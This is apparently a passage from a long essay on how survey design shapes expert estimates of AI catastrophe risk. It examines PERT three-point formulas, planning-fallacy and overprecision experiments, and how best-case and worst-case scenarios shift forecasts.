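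These averages partly reflect the choice of test curves, many of which have nearly all their probability in a small part of the range. On the curve where PERT does worst, with a scale from 0 to 100, the most likely value is 1.7 and the true mean is 3.2. The formula gives 17.8 because it puts a sixth of the weight on a maximum that is almost impossible. PERT would do much better on curves that fill their range, but beliefs about a small risk often look like the curves on which it fails, with most of the probability near zero and a theoretical maximum of 100%.

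The Pearson-Tukey method has limits too. For a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1.5, which is as wide as the expert's belief in the earlier example, it understates the mean by 8% and the variance by 77%. Keefer and Bodily advise against using any three-point approximation for very skewed or sharply peaked distributions.

Later work supports their main finding. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* (Keefer and Verdini, 1993) offers formulas that are several orders of magnitude more accurate than PERT's on beta distributions, provided the inputs are accurate. *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* (Khan, Bickel and Hammond, 2023) compares those two distributions with others that have the same limits and most likely value. It reports significant errors and finds that curves based on the median tend to fit better than curves based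 on the most likely value.

A median helps because it specifies how much probability is on each side of it, which a most likely value doesn't. It is also easier to check, since the interviewer can ask whether the true value is as likely to be above it as below. But it wouldn't distinguish Ana from Ben.

### What "worst case" means

The PERT curve treats the pessimistic answer as an absolute limit, but the Navy team didn't ask engineers for one. It first described the pessimistic time as one that the task wouldn't exceed, "barring 'acts of God'", such as wrecks, unusual strikes, or the failure of a research project that every expert had expected to succeed. Later in the same passage, the team suggested a time that one in a hundred similar tasks might need. An engineer who followed that suggestion would give roughly a 99th percentile, which the formula would then treat as the 100th.

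The definition of "worst case" matters a lot for AI catastrophe. An expert who regards extinction as an act of God leaves it out of the worst case. If "worst case" means an absolute limit, an expert who names extinction is saying only that it is possible. If it means the 5th percentile, the same answer implies a probability of at least 5%, because extinction is the worst possible outcome and can be the 5th percentile only if it has at least that much probability. Under this definition Ben would still name extinction, but Ana, who gives it 1%, would have to name a good future as her worst case, which would sound strange to anyone who hadn't read the instructions.

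Critics of PERT argued early on for replacing absolute limits with percentiles. Rodgers reports that Moder and Phillips proposed the 10th and 90th percentiles, because nobody can estimate from experience a limit that, in theory, nobody has ever reached. Frank Grubbs thought that estimating end points was risky even with a known sample.

In the first of two tests of the idea, Rodgers compared how wide different curves are, measured in their own standard deviations. Between absolute limits, a uniform distribution is 3.5 standard deviations wide and a PERT-style beta curve is 6, while a bell curve has no limits. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, uniform, triangular, beta and bell curves are all 3.1 to 3.4 standard deviations wide. An analyst who divides that distance by 3.2 therefore gets nearly the right standard deviation without knowing the curve's shape.

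Rodgers then asked 100 people, a quarter of them trained in PERT, to estimate the time for a job from samples of past times for its parts. The true variance was 5.29. Estimates of the absolute limits gave an average variance of 2.5, and estimates of the 5% points gave 4.3. The means didn't differ significantly between methods. Absolute limits also did badly in Keefer and Bodily's test, but there the inputs were perfect and PERT made the spread far too wide. Rodgers's participants had to guess, and their ranges were too narrow, as people's ranges often are. So whether PERT's spread is too wide or too narrow depends on whether people really give absolute limits.

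The PERT estimate depends heavily on the interviewer's instructions. The lognormal expert's belief about the chance of catastrophe has a mode of 0.1%, a median of 1% and a mean of 3.1%. If the interviewer asks for absolute limits, the expert answers 0% and 100%, and the PERT mean is about 17%. If the interviewer asks for the 5th and 95th percentiles, the expert answers 0.08% and 11.8%, and the same formula gives about 2%, a factor of eight lower for the same belief. The Pearson-Tukey weights give 2.8%, much closer to the expert's actual mean.

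Treating percentiles as limits also cuts off the tail. For this expert, the top 5% of the belief distribution accounts for 44% of the overall chance of catastrophe, and a PERT curve that stops at 11.8% omits that entire tail. Keefer and Bodily found the same kind of loss when they used the 5th and 95th percentiles as the limits of triangular distributions. The means were accurate to within 0.3% on average, but the variances were more than 50% too low. Some modellers avoid this by adjusting the curve's limits until the curve matches the experts' percentiles, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does.

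### PERT's original purpose

Project planners who use PERT can tolerate many of these errors because they add up the times of many tasks, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The total also tends towards a bell curve even when the individual tasks don't follow one, so the Navy team needed only a mean and a variance for each task. Rodgers's experiment is reassuring about the means, which hardly changed with the choice between limits and percentiles.

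Roos and den Hertog (2021), in *A distributionally robust analysis of the program evaluation and review technique*, tested how much the assumed beta curve matters for a whole project. They took a standard library of test projects, kept each task's limits and mean fixed, and calculated the longest expected duration that any distribution could produce. When task times could deviate by up to 15%, that duration was less than 1% above PERT's estimate on average and never more than 3% above it. So if the means are right, the shape of the curve makes little difference to the expected finishing date. They took the means as given, so they didn't test whether $(a + 4m + b)/6$ gives the right mean.

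They did confirm that PERT is optimistic. Its estimate is the shortest expected duration consistent with the tasks' means and limits, because it follows only the chain of tasks with the longest average time. The Navy team knew about this bias and gave an example in which two parallel tasks each take a year on average, with a standard deviation of a month. Finishing both takes about twelve and a half months on average, but PERT gives twelve. The team guessed that the error for the whole programme might be a couple of months and accepted it to keep the calculation simple.

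A project manager can tolerate an error of that size and correct the schedule as tasks finish. The tail of any one task also has little effect on the total for a project with a hundred others. Extinction is a single event that nobody can average with others or correct afterwards. Its probability lies entirely in the tail of the curve, where PERT's designers could tolerate errors.

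## How people produce best-case, most likely and worst-case answers

Keefer and Bodily tested PERT with perfect inputs, but in practice people have to estimate those inputs. Psychologists have compared such estimates with what happened afterwards. Much of this work concerns ordinary deadlines, because researchers can check the answers within weeks.

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. Each gave three dates for handing in the thesis: a best guess, a date "if everything went as well as it possibly could", and a date if everything went as badly as it could.

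| | Average days from the call | Students who had finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

The PERT formula combines the students' three answers into an estimate of 35.3 days, which is only slightly longer than their best guess and 20 days shorter than the actual average. That average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. About half of the students needed longer than their own worst case, whereas the Navy team had suggested a pessimistic time that only one task in a hundred would need.

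Students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. The worst-case dates were much less biased than the best guesses, but for individual students they were off by about as much, an average of 23 days counting errors in either direction.

### Students who set the worst case aside

If people plan too hopefully, thinking through a worst case might make them more realistic. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, tested this idea in five experiments. In Experiment 1, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for completing it. The students then said when they would finish if the scenario came true, and when they thought they would actually finish. The dates below are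 in days before the deadline, so a negative number means a late assignment.

| | Best case | Realistic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date implied by the scenario | 2.37 | 1.43 | −0.74 |
| Final prediction | 1.51 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| Actual date | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Problems mentioned | 0.13 | 0.48 | 5.85 |
| Writer's rating of plausibility (0 to 10) | 7.38 | 8.63 | 4.22 |

The students' realistic scenarios were much like the best cases. Students who wrote realistic scenarios were not told to assume that things would go well, yet they mentioned only one problem for every two students. Independent raters gave the realistic scenarios 7.4 out of 10 for optimism, compared with 8.5 for the best cases and 2.7 for the worst.

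Students in the worst-case group imagined finishing late, but they still predicted that they would finish more than a day early, much as the other two groups did. Across the three groups, students expected on average to finish 1.35 days before the deadline and finished almost exactly on it, and 67% finished later than they had predicted.

These students had a fair reason to doubt their worst cases, which contained nearly six separate problems on average. All of those problems would be very unlikely to happen together, but at least one could still be likely, as with the monthly shocks in Lifland's example. A student who rightly rejects the worst-case story can still be wrong to go back to a plan without any problems. A detailed story of AI catastrophe has the same weakness, because each added step makes that story less likely, while catastrophe could also happen in other ways.

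Newby-Clark and colleagues also point out that no student predicted missing the deadline, but 20% missed it. This is weaker evidence of optimism than the average error of more than a day and the two thirds of students who finished later than they predicted. Each student gave only one date, and a student who saw a 20% chance of being late could still sensibly name a date before the deadline.

In Experiment 2, the researchers tried to get less extreme alternatives. They asked 107 students to describe how they would complete an assignment, then to imagine that this didn't happen and describe what would happen instead, and then to do the same again. The three scenarios had them finishing 1.87, 1.66 and 0.88 days early. Their final prediction was 1.73 days early, and only the first scenario helped to predict it statistically. The students rated their first scenario 8 out of 10 for plausibility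 and their third 3. On average they finished about one day early, which was closest to the third scenario.

Experiment 3 came closest to a test of the three-case format. Some students wrote a best case and then a worst case, others wrote them in the opposite order, and a control group wrote neither. The three groups' final predictions didn't differ significantly. Whichever order students used, their final predictions were strongly related to their best-case dates but not significantly related to their worst-case dates. As in Experiment 2, the pessimistic dates were more accurate than the optimistic ones.

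The experiment had only 99 students, though, and their predictions varied by several days. Students who wrote the worst case first predicted finishing 1.17 days early, compared with 2.01 days in the control group. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Its results are stronger evidence against a large effect of writing a worst case than against a modest one.

### Forecasts about somebody else's task

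The worst cases in the first three experiments were both pessimistic and implausible, so either quality could explain why students ignored them. To separate the two, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 98 students in Experiment 4 to write scenarios about completing their own income tax returns. Each scenario had to be either optimistic (posted four weeks early) or pessimistic (posted on the day of the deadline), and either plausible or implausible. To hide the purpose, they told the students that other people would use the scenarios in a study of detecting exaggeration. In Experiment 5, another 98 students each read one of these scenarios and predicted when its writer would post the return. The table gives the predictions in days before the deadline.

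| Scenario | Writer's own prediction | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic, implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic, plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic, implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

Writers took account of plausibility only when the scenario was optimistic. A pessimistic scenario did not significantly change their predictions, even when they considered it likely. Readers, by contrast, predicted an average of 21.6 days after an optimistic scenario and 6.4 after a pessimistic one, although they had seen the instructions and knew that the researchers had dictated the tone and the date.

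Paying attention to bad news didn't make the readers' predictions accurate. In cases where the researchers knew the outcome, readers of pessimistic scenarios predicted a finish 6 days before the deadline, but the actual figure was 13 days. Readers of optimistic scenarios predicted 20 days, but the actual figure was 11. An earlier experiment by Buehler and colleagues had similar results. Students expected to finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Observers who knew each student's plans, past record or both predicted 8.5 days, and mentioned possible problems about four times as often as the students had.

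Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people dismiss pessimistic scenarios about their own tasks because they want to finish early and believe they can overcome obstacles. Their comparison of people who wrote scenarios with people who read them doesn't completely isolate motivation, because the readers also knew less about the task, and reading someone else's scenario can have its own effects.

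### Which role an AI forecaster plays

A researcher who answers a survey about extinction is mostly an observer, because no single respondent controls the outcome. If the difference between writers and readers carries over, a pessimistic scenario could change the researcher's forecast a good deal, and might change it too much.

Survey respondents have a personal stake in the outcome, since extinction would include them. Newby-Clark and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of people who also had a stake. In one, people imagined that Ford or Carter would win the 1976 presidential election, and in the other, graduating students explained why their job search might go badly. Imagining or explaining an outcome they didn't want still changed their forecasts. The researchers suggest this happened because people feel less control over an election or a job offer than over their own homework. Survey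 respondents probably feel even less control over the future of AI, so they are more like the voters than students doing homework.

A developer forecasting its own project is closer to the students. Suppose a company predicts when it will have a reliable test for dangerous behaviour in its next model. Its staff know the plan in detail, want it to succeed and expect to solve any problems. The student experiments suggest that their "realistic" date will resemble a best case, and that asking them for a worst case won't move it much. Optimism about safety work would lower the company's risk estimate, but optimism about how quickly it can build the model could raise the estimate by bringing forward the date when the danger begins.

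Both comparisons are inferences from studies of homework and tax returns. Late assignments are ordinary and familiar to students, and the students predicted when they would finish rather than estimating the probability of a disaster. Newby-Clark and colleagues didn't ask them how likely they were to miss the deadline, so the experiments can't show whether writing a worst case would have changed their estimate of that probability.

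### Why ranges come out too narrow

Worst and best cases also mark the ends of a range, and people's ranges are usually too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. Moore and Healy report that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer to a factual question, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it less than half the time. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, students' 98% ranges missed the truth 42% of the time instead of 2%. They later urged some students to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", which raised the share of the students' 50% ranges that contained the truth from 33% to 43%.

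A popular explanation for overly narrow ranges is anchoring, which means starting from some number and adjusting too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. In theory, people giving a range start from their best guess and adjust too little in each direction. If so, the three-point format could narrow ranges further by drawing attention to the most likely value.

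*Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) tested the theory by varying what people did before giving a range. The table shows the share of ranges that contained the true value for unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore.

| Before giving the range | 50% ranges | 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 34–35% |
| Thought of a best guess | not tested | 35% |
| Wrote down a best guess | 42–47% | 40–45% |
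| Saw another person's best guess | 27–33% | 31–35% |

Writing down a best guess made people less overprecise, whereas a simple anchoring theory implies it would make them more so. Seeing another person's guess pulled people's estimates towards it but didn't make their ranges significantly less accurate than those of people who saw no guess.

In the last experiment, some participants also rated their ability to estimate each quantity. The average rating was 4.3 out of 10 for those who had done nothing first, 3.5 for those who had written down a guess, and 5.1 for those who had seen someone else's guess. Writing down a guess seems to remind people how little they know, while seeing someone else's seems to make them too confident. On this evidence, asking for the most likely value before the two extremes does no harm and may help slightly. Showing respondents the median from an earlier survey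 first would be riskier.

In the table, ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so about as often as other people's 50% ranges, so the stated percentage seems to have had little effect on the answers. Familiarity mattered more. About half of the students' 50% ranges contained the truth for things they had seen many times, such as a soft-drink can, but AI catastrophe is an unfamiliar quantity.

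McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that experts and novices were about equally overconfident. They asked information technology professionals and university students to estimate ranges for quantities about the technology industry and the university. On the subject they knew, people gave ranges that were centred closer to the true values but were also narrower, and the two differences cancelled out. A narrow range from an AI researcher is therefore weak evidence that the researcher knows the answer.

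### Two kinds of uncertainty

Drivers who forecast the next trip to the airport are uncertain about two things. Traffic varies from day to day, and the driver may also be wrong about the average trip. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. If the two are independent, the spread of the forecast should be

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{aleatory}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{epistemic}}^2}.$$

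Suppose trip times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the driver's belief about the average also has a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A driver who allows only for traffic will give 90% ranges that contain the actual trip time 76% of the time. If the standard deviation of the driver's belief is 20 minutes, that falls to 54%.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found this kind of mistake when they asked people about everyday quantities such as commuting times and house prices. People's distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, so they had a decent sense of how much commutes vary. But they made little allowance for being wrong about the distribution itself. They knew their knowledge was limited but didn't know how to reflect that in their probabilities.

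*Wide of the Mark* reports that people's distributions for chance devices with known odds are too wide rather than too narrow. The same idea explains this seemingly contradictory result. Soll and colleagues explain that such a distribution can be wider than the true one and still too narrow for someone who doesn't know exactly what the true one is.

Commuters can see how traffic varies from day to day, but nobody can collect a sample of civilizations that built advanced AI and count the survivors. Nearly all of the uncertainty about extinction is therefore epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from random variation. People allow too little for this kind of uncertainty.

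### How the question changes the hit rate

How a researcher asks for a range greatly affects how often it contains the truth. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked for 80% ranges in two ways. When people gave the whole range at once, it contained the truth 39% of the time. This rose to 57% when they answered separate questions, giving a low value they were 90% sure was below the truth and a high value they were 90% sure was above it. Separate questions may make people search their memories twice, once for reasons the number might be low and once for reasons it might be high. Worst-case and best-case questions share this advantage, but they usually don't tell people how sure to be.

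People do better still when they don't have to produce a range. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) found in two experiments that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given range contained the answer. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, which is closer to judging a given outcome than to producing a range. The 5% median may be wrong for other reasons, but the low hit rates of ranges don't show that it is too low. Findings about ranges apply more directly to low, best and high estimates of the same probability. Other question designs also widen ranges.

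### The wish to be informative

Some psychologists doubt that narrow ranges mainly reflect false certainty. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argue that people trade accuracy against informativeness. In one of their studies, people compared two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, which was 159. About 90% preferred an estimate of 140 to 150 over one of 50 to 300, although only the wider range included the correct number.

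In later studies reported in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) put the same 42 questions to three groups. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, another gave 95% ranges, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. Their ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. The widths didn't differ significantly, so people told to be 95% sure gave roughly the same ranges as people answering a friend. To be right 95% of the time, they would have had to make their ranges about 17 times wider. For example, a driver who normally says "30 to 40 minutes" would have to say "under two hours".

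The ranges were still useful for comparing answers, because people gave wider ones where their errors were larger. In these studies, ranges were better at indicating the likely size of the error than at containing the true value.

People seem to feel the most pressure to be informative when they know least. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with little knowledge often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even though they could choose how precise to be. When "don't know" was an option, they could avoid choosing between an answer too vague to be useful and one they weren't confident in. An AI researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.01% to 60% may suspect that this range sounds useless and give 1% to 10% instead.

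A wish to be informative can't explain all overprecision. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes a test in which people guess a quantity instead of giving a range. An error in one direction is worse than an error in the other, and the researchers measure how far people shift their guesses to be safe. For example, a driver who will miss a flight by arriving late should allow much more than the typical travel time, and the less the driver knows about the traffic, the larger that margin should be. People shifted their guesses less than their actual knowledge warranted. Too small a margin doesn't make a guess more informative, so at least some of the overprecision must be real overconfidence.

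The cause of a missing tail hardly matters to someone reading a published range, but it matters to whoever writes the question. An expert who trims a range to sound useful might give the full one if told that wide answers are welcome, while an overconfident expert needs more help than that.

### Narrow ranges and hopeful central values

A range can miss the truth because it is too narrow or because its middle is in the wrong place. The thesis students made both mistakes. Four of the 37 finished before their best-case date, 14 finished between their best and worst cases, and 19 took longer than their worst case. If the ranges had been too narrow but correctly placed, the misses would have been split more evenly between early and late. People answering trivia questions usually only make their ranges too narrow, since they have no reason to hope for a particular answer.

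The two mistakes affect an estimate of AI catastrophe differently. The expert with the lognormal belief has a median of 1% and a true 90% range of 0.08% to 11.8%, so the top is about 140 times the bottom. In Block and Harper's experiments with 90% ranges, the top was typically only four or five times the bottom. If the expert gives a range with a ratio of 4.5, it runs from 0.47% to 2.1% and contains just 38% of the expert's own belief. An analyst who takes it for a 90% range will fit a curve that is much too narrow. The table shows the overall chance of catastrophe (the mean) that results from each mistake.

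| | True spread | Range too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Central value 1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Central value 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Here, the narrow range distorts the mean more than a central value that is too low by half. The error is also invisible, because the expert's best guess is exactly right and only the tail is missing. For an expert who thinks catastrophe is probable, the effect is smaller and in the opposite direction. With a median of 70% and the same spread in log-odds, the same narrowing raises the mean from about 65% to about 69%, because the missing tail now consists of low probabilities of catastrophe.

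No known experiment shows whether AI experts' central values are biased towards optimism. The best remedy in the student experiments was to have students recall how earlier assignments had gone and work out what that meant for the current one, which removed the optimistic bias in one study by Buehler and colleagues. AI experts can do this for a research schedule, but they couldn't use it to correct any optimism about catastrophe, because there are no earlier AI catastrophes to recall.

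## How seeing best-case and worst-case scenarios changes a forecast

The students Newby-Clark studied mostly ignored the worst cases they had written for themselves, while people who read someone else's scenario changed their forecasts a lot. Someone who forecasts AI from a set of published scenarios is in the same position as those readers. Government planners have used such sets since the 1950s and companies since the 1960s. Some practitioners have strong views about how many scenarios a set should contain and whether any should come with a probability.

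### What scenario planning is for

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made scenario planning famous. Pierre Wack, who directed this work in the 1970s, describes it in *Scenarios* (1985). He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so managers come to trust their forecasts in quiet years, but the forecasts fail when a major change comes.

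In France, Shell's planners first combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalize the oil market, into four scenarios. Managers couldn't base any decision on them. The next set, with one "surprise-free" future and three variations, had the same problem. Wack concluded that quantifying an obvious uncertainty, for example by saying that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel, is no use. A useful scenario explains what would have to happen for the price to reach $40, and so changes how managers think the market works. By that standard, worst, best and most likely values for AI have the same flaw as Shell's early scenarios if they come without an explanation of what would lead to them.

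In 1972 Shell's planners showed managers what would have to happen for their comfortable view of the future to come true. One scenario, in which oil supply kept up with demand, needed three "miracles". The first was that explorers would find enough oil in every major region. Shell's staff gave each region about a 30% chance. If the regions were independent, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be 2.7% for three regions and 0.24% for five. Wack rejected single forecasts, but this argument depends on probabilities. It impressed Shell's top management, though no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the following months. The oil shock came in the autumn of 1973.

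Many practitioners still refuse to say how probable their scenarios are. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, finds their reasons strong in business planning. Nobody can calculate the probability of a complicated story about markets and politics, and managers who helped write the story already know what it assumes. A detailed story is also very unlikely to come true exactly as written, so giving four stories probabilities that add up to 100% makes sense only if each one stands for a large group of similar futures.

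### The middle scenario

*Scenario forecasting*, a section of the OTexts forecasting textbook, describes "best", "middle" and "worst" cases as the usual set. Some scenario planners advise against using these three. Stratfor's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), a practitioner's column, warns that people given three scenarios tend to pick the most moderate or plausible one and "forget about the other two", and recommends using four. McKinsey, the consultancy, also lists planning only for the most likely scenario as a mistake to avoid.

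Suppose a panel gives slow AI progress a 30% chance, moderate progress 45% and rapid progress 25%, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 3% and 15% respectively. The overall chance of catastrophe is 5.4%, most of it from the rapid scenario. A reader who takes the moderate scenario as the forecast would put it at 3%. That underestimate comes from the reader ignoring the other two scenarios, not from the panel's estimates.

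The usual way to get four scenarios is to choose two important uncertainties and combine their extremes, as Shell did in France. This leaves no middle scenario, but readers can settle on a familiar one just as easily. Stratfor's columnist gives the example of planners for a Detroit carmaker in 1984, who combined high or low fuel prices with traditional or changing consumer values. The scenario with cheap fuel and traditional buyers was the "official future" that Detroit had been planning on for decades. Wack thought surprise-free scenarios rarely came true, but he always included one because managers would reject the whole set if they didn't recognize their own outlook in it.

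The advice to use four scenarios comes from experience with clients rather than from a controlled comparison. Rohr and Batley, in *Use of scenarios in transport modelling*, found no consensus in transport planning on how many scenarios a study needs. Wack thought Shell's six scenarios in 1972 were far too many.

### Opposite scenarios make each other look more extreme

A forecast for one scenario shouldn't depend on which other scenarios the forecaster is asked about. For example, someone estimating how long the drive to the airport takes when an accident has closed a lane should give the same answer whether or not they are also asked about an empty road.

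*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Some participants saw only that scenario, and others also saw the opposite one. Those who saw both gave higher forecasts under the best case and lower ones under the worst case, which psychologists call a contrast effect. They were also more confident in their forecasts, although the second scenario described a different future and gave no information about the first.

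Nobody has measured a contrast effect for AI catastrophe, but it could push a forecaster's estimates for different scenarios further apart. For example, a hypothetical forecaster who sees each scenario alone might give catastrophe a 3% chance under slow progress and a 12% chance under rapid progress, but change these to 1% and 18% after seeing the scenarios together.

| | Scenarios seen alone | Scenarios seen together |
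|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if progress is slow | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid | 12% | 18% |
| Overall chance if rapid progress has a 10% probability | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Overall chance if rapid progress has a 50% probability | 7.5% | 9.5% |

The same contrast effect lowers the overall estimate for someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely and raises it for someone who thinks it is likely. With these figures, the overall estimate stays the same if the forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Whatever chance the forecaster gives it, the contrast exaggerates the gap between the scenarios. Rapid progress looks four times as dangerous as slow progress when the forecaster sees each scenario alone, and 18 times as dangerous when they appear together. A policymaker who reads the gap as the benefit of slowing down would therefore overestimate that benefit.

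When people give a low and a high value for the same quantity, their ranges are usually too narrow. A contrast effect might help by pushing the two values apart, but the extra confidence is harder to justify.

### Best and worst cases beside a record of the past

Contrast affects forecasts that assume the best-case or worst-case scenario is true. Most decisions need a forecast that assumes neither, and for these forecasts the scenarios are meant to remind people how uncertain the future is. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested whether scenarios have this effect.

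The 68 participants were business students finishing a forecasting course at Bilkent University. Each received graphs of demand for six phones and tablets over the past 20 weeks, forecast the next week's demand for each product, and estimated the probability that actual demand would be within 5% of the forecast. They then decided how many units of each product to make, up to 750 in total. One group had only the graphs. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews and a well-chosen price, and the pessimistic one mentioned a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

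The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125, whatever demand had been in the latest weeks.

| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average error of the forecast (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Share of demand met, on average | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
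| Expected total sales (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |

The scenarios increased the average error by about 40%, or 0.8 to 1 times the standard deviation between participants, which is a large effect for a few sentences of text. A standard forecasting program, given only the past figures, had an average error of 10.7. Students who saw the scenarios also made worse production plans. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the program's and kept each student's adjustment, the three groups' plans no longer differed significantly, so the worse plans seem to have come from the worse forecasts.

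The scenarios made forecasts neither higher nor lower on average. But people who extrapolate from a graph give too much weight to the last point, and the scenarios made them give it even more. For the steadier products, the researchers' statistical model estimates that when the last week was 10 units above a product's average, the forecast rose by about 10.6 units without scenarios and 15.2 with them. For one phone, demand was 99 in the last week and averaged about 122 over 20 weeks. The model implies a forecast of about 99 without scenarios and about 92 with them. Goodwin and his co-authors think students concentrated on whichever scenario matched the latest movement and discounted the other. They inferred this from the pattern of errors and didn't observe what the students paid attention to.

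The experiment's design put the scenarios at a disadvantage. A random number generator had already fixed demand, so the supplier dispute had no effect on it and any response to the story counted as a mistake. A real manager, by contrast, would learn something from hearing of such a dispute. Still, the experiment shows that a hopeful and a gloomy story don't simply cancel out, even for students trained in forecasting. The students didn't notice the harm, and rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at more than 4 out of 5.

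If AI forecasters react in the same way, showing them a pair of opposite scenarios would exaggerate the effect of the latest news on their forecasts. In 2026, when forecasters were moving their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier, the pair would have drawn attention to the rapid scenario and probably raised estimates of catastrophe. After a year of disappointing models, it would draw attention to the slow scenario and probably lower them. A survey that used the same scenarios every year would therefore show larger swings in opinion than one that used none.

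The strength of the wording made no significant difference in this experiment, where everyone in the scenario groups read both a hopeful and a gloomy scenario. It did matter in a later study by members of the same team, in which 118 people each read only one scenario. Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020), in *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, report that individual forecasts depended on whether the scenario was hopeful or gloomy and on how strongly it was worded. Participants also gave a best-case value, a worst-case value and the probability that actual demand would fall between them. Asking for that probability is an easy way to find out what a respondent means by "worst case", which the Navy's original PERT questions left unclear.

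### Confidence goes up, down or nowhere

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence, though planners often recommend them for that purpose. In a study published in 1993, Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast quantities they had chosen themselves, such as profit margins or market shares. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996 with psychology students who forecast quantities such as the world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

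An earlier experiment by Schnaars and Topol (1987) comes closest to the three-case format. They gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios along with past sales figures. According to Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, the scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. In their own experiment, Goodwin and colleagues found no significant change in overconfidence, which was very large in every group. A perfect forecast of 125 had a 38% chance of being within 5% of the next week's demand for the steadier products and a 20% chance for the more variable ones. The students' answers typically implied a chance of almost 80% for both. Slides by Önkal and colleagues list "Scenarios reduce overconfidence" among that experiment's results, but the published figures don't support that.

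In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest two reasons why the 1993 and 1996 results conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about the quantities they were forecasting. The two studies also measured different things. After reading about an unexpected danger, someone can widen their range and still feel surer of their middle estimate, because a vivid story makes the subject feel familiar.

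Phadnis and colleagues then ran workshops with transport executives and public planners, who judged whether agencies should build particular roads, railways and port facilities over the next 30 years. Each expert studied one scenario in depth in the morning and heard about all the others in the afternoon. At a state transport department, 55% of the 343 individual judgements changed in some way, but the overall distribution of confidence didn't change significantly. At a port, 69% of 285 judgements changed, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

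The scenarios changed these experts' judgements, but in different directions. Experts favoured an investment more if it proved useful in their assigned scenario and less if it didn't. After hearing all the scenarios, they also preferred more flexible investments, as scenario planners hope. At the transport department, the share of "no" votes rose from 20% to 27%. The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effects. Still, these were experts advising on real decisions, and given their responses, it looks unlikely that scenarios uniformly raise or lower confidence.

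Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal cite Newby-Clark's experiments in suggesting that writing scenarios may reduce overconfidence where reading them doesn't. Those experiments give the idea little support, because pessimistic scenarios influenced the people who read them but not the people who wrote them. Writing about something other than one's own work might have a different effect.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

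Schoemaker explains his wider ranges by saying that scenarios counteract one bias with another. The useful bias is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. "AI causes a war over Taiwan in 2031 after a false missile alarm" can't be more probable than "AI causes a war", but the longer version is easier to imagine and may seem more likely. People who read a detailed account of an extreme future therefore take that future more seriously and widen a range that was too narrow.

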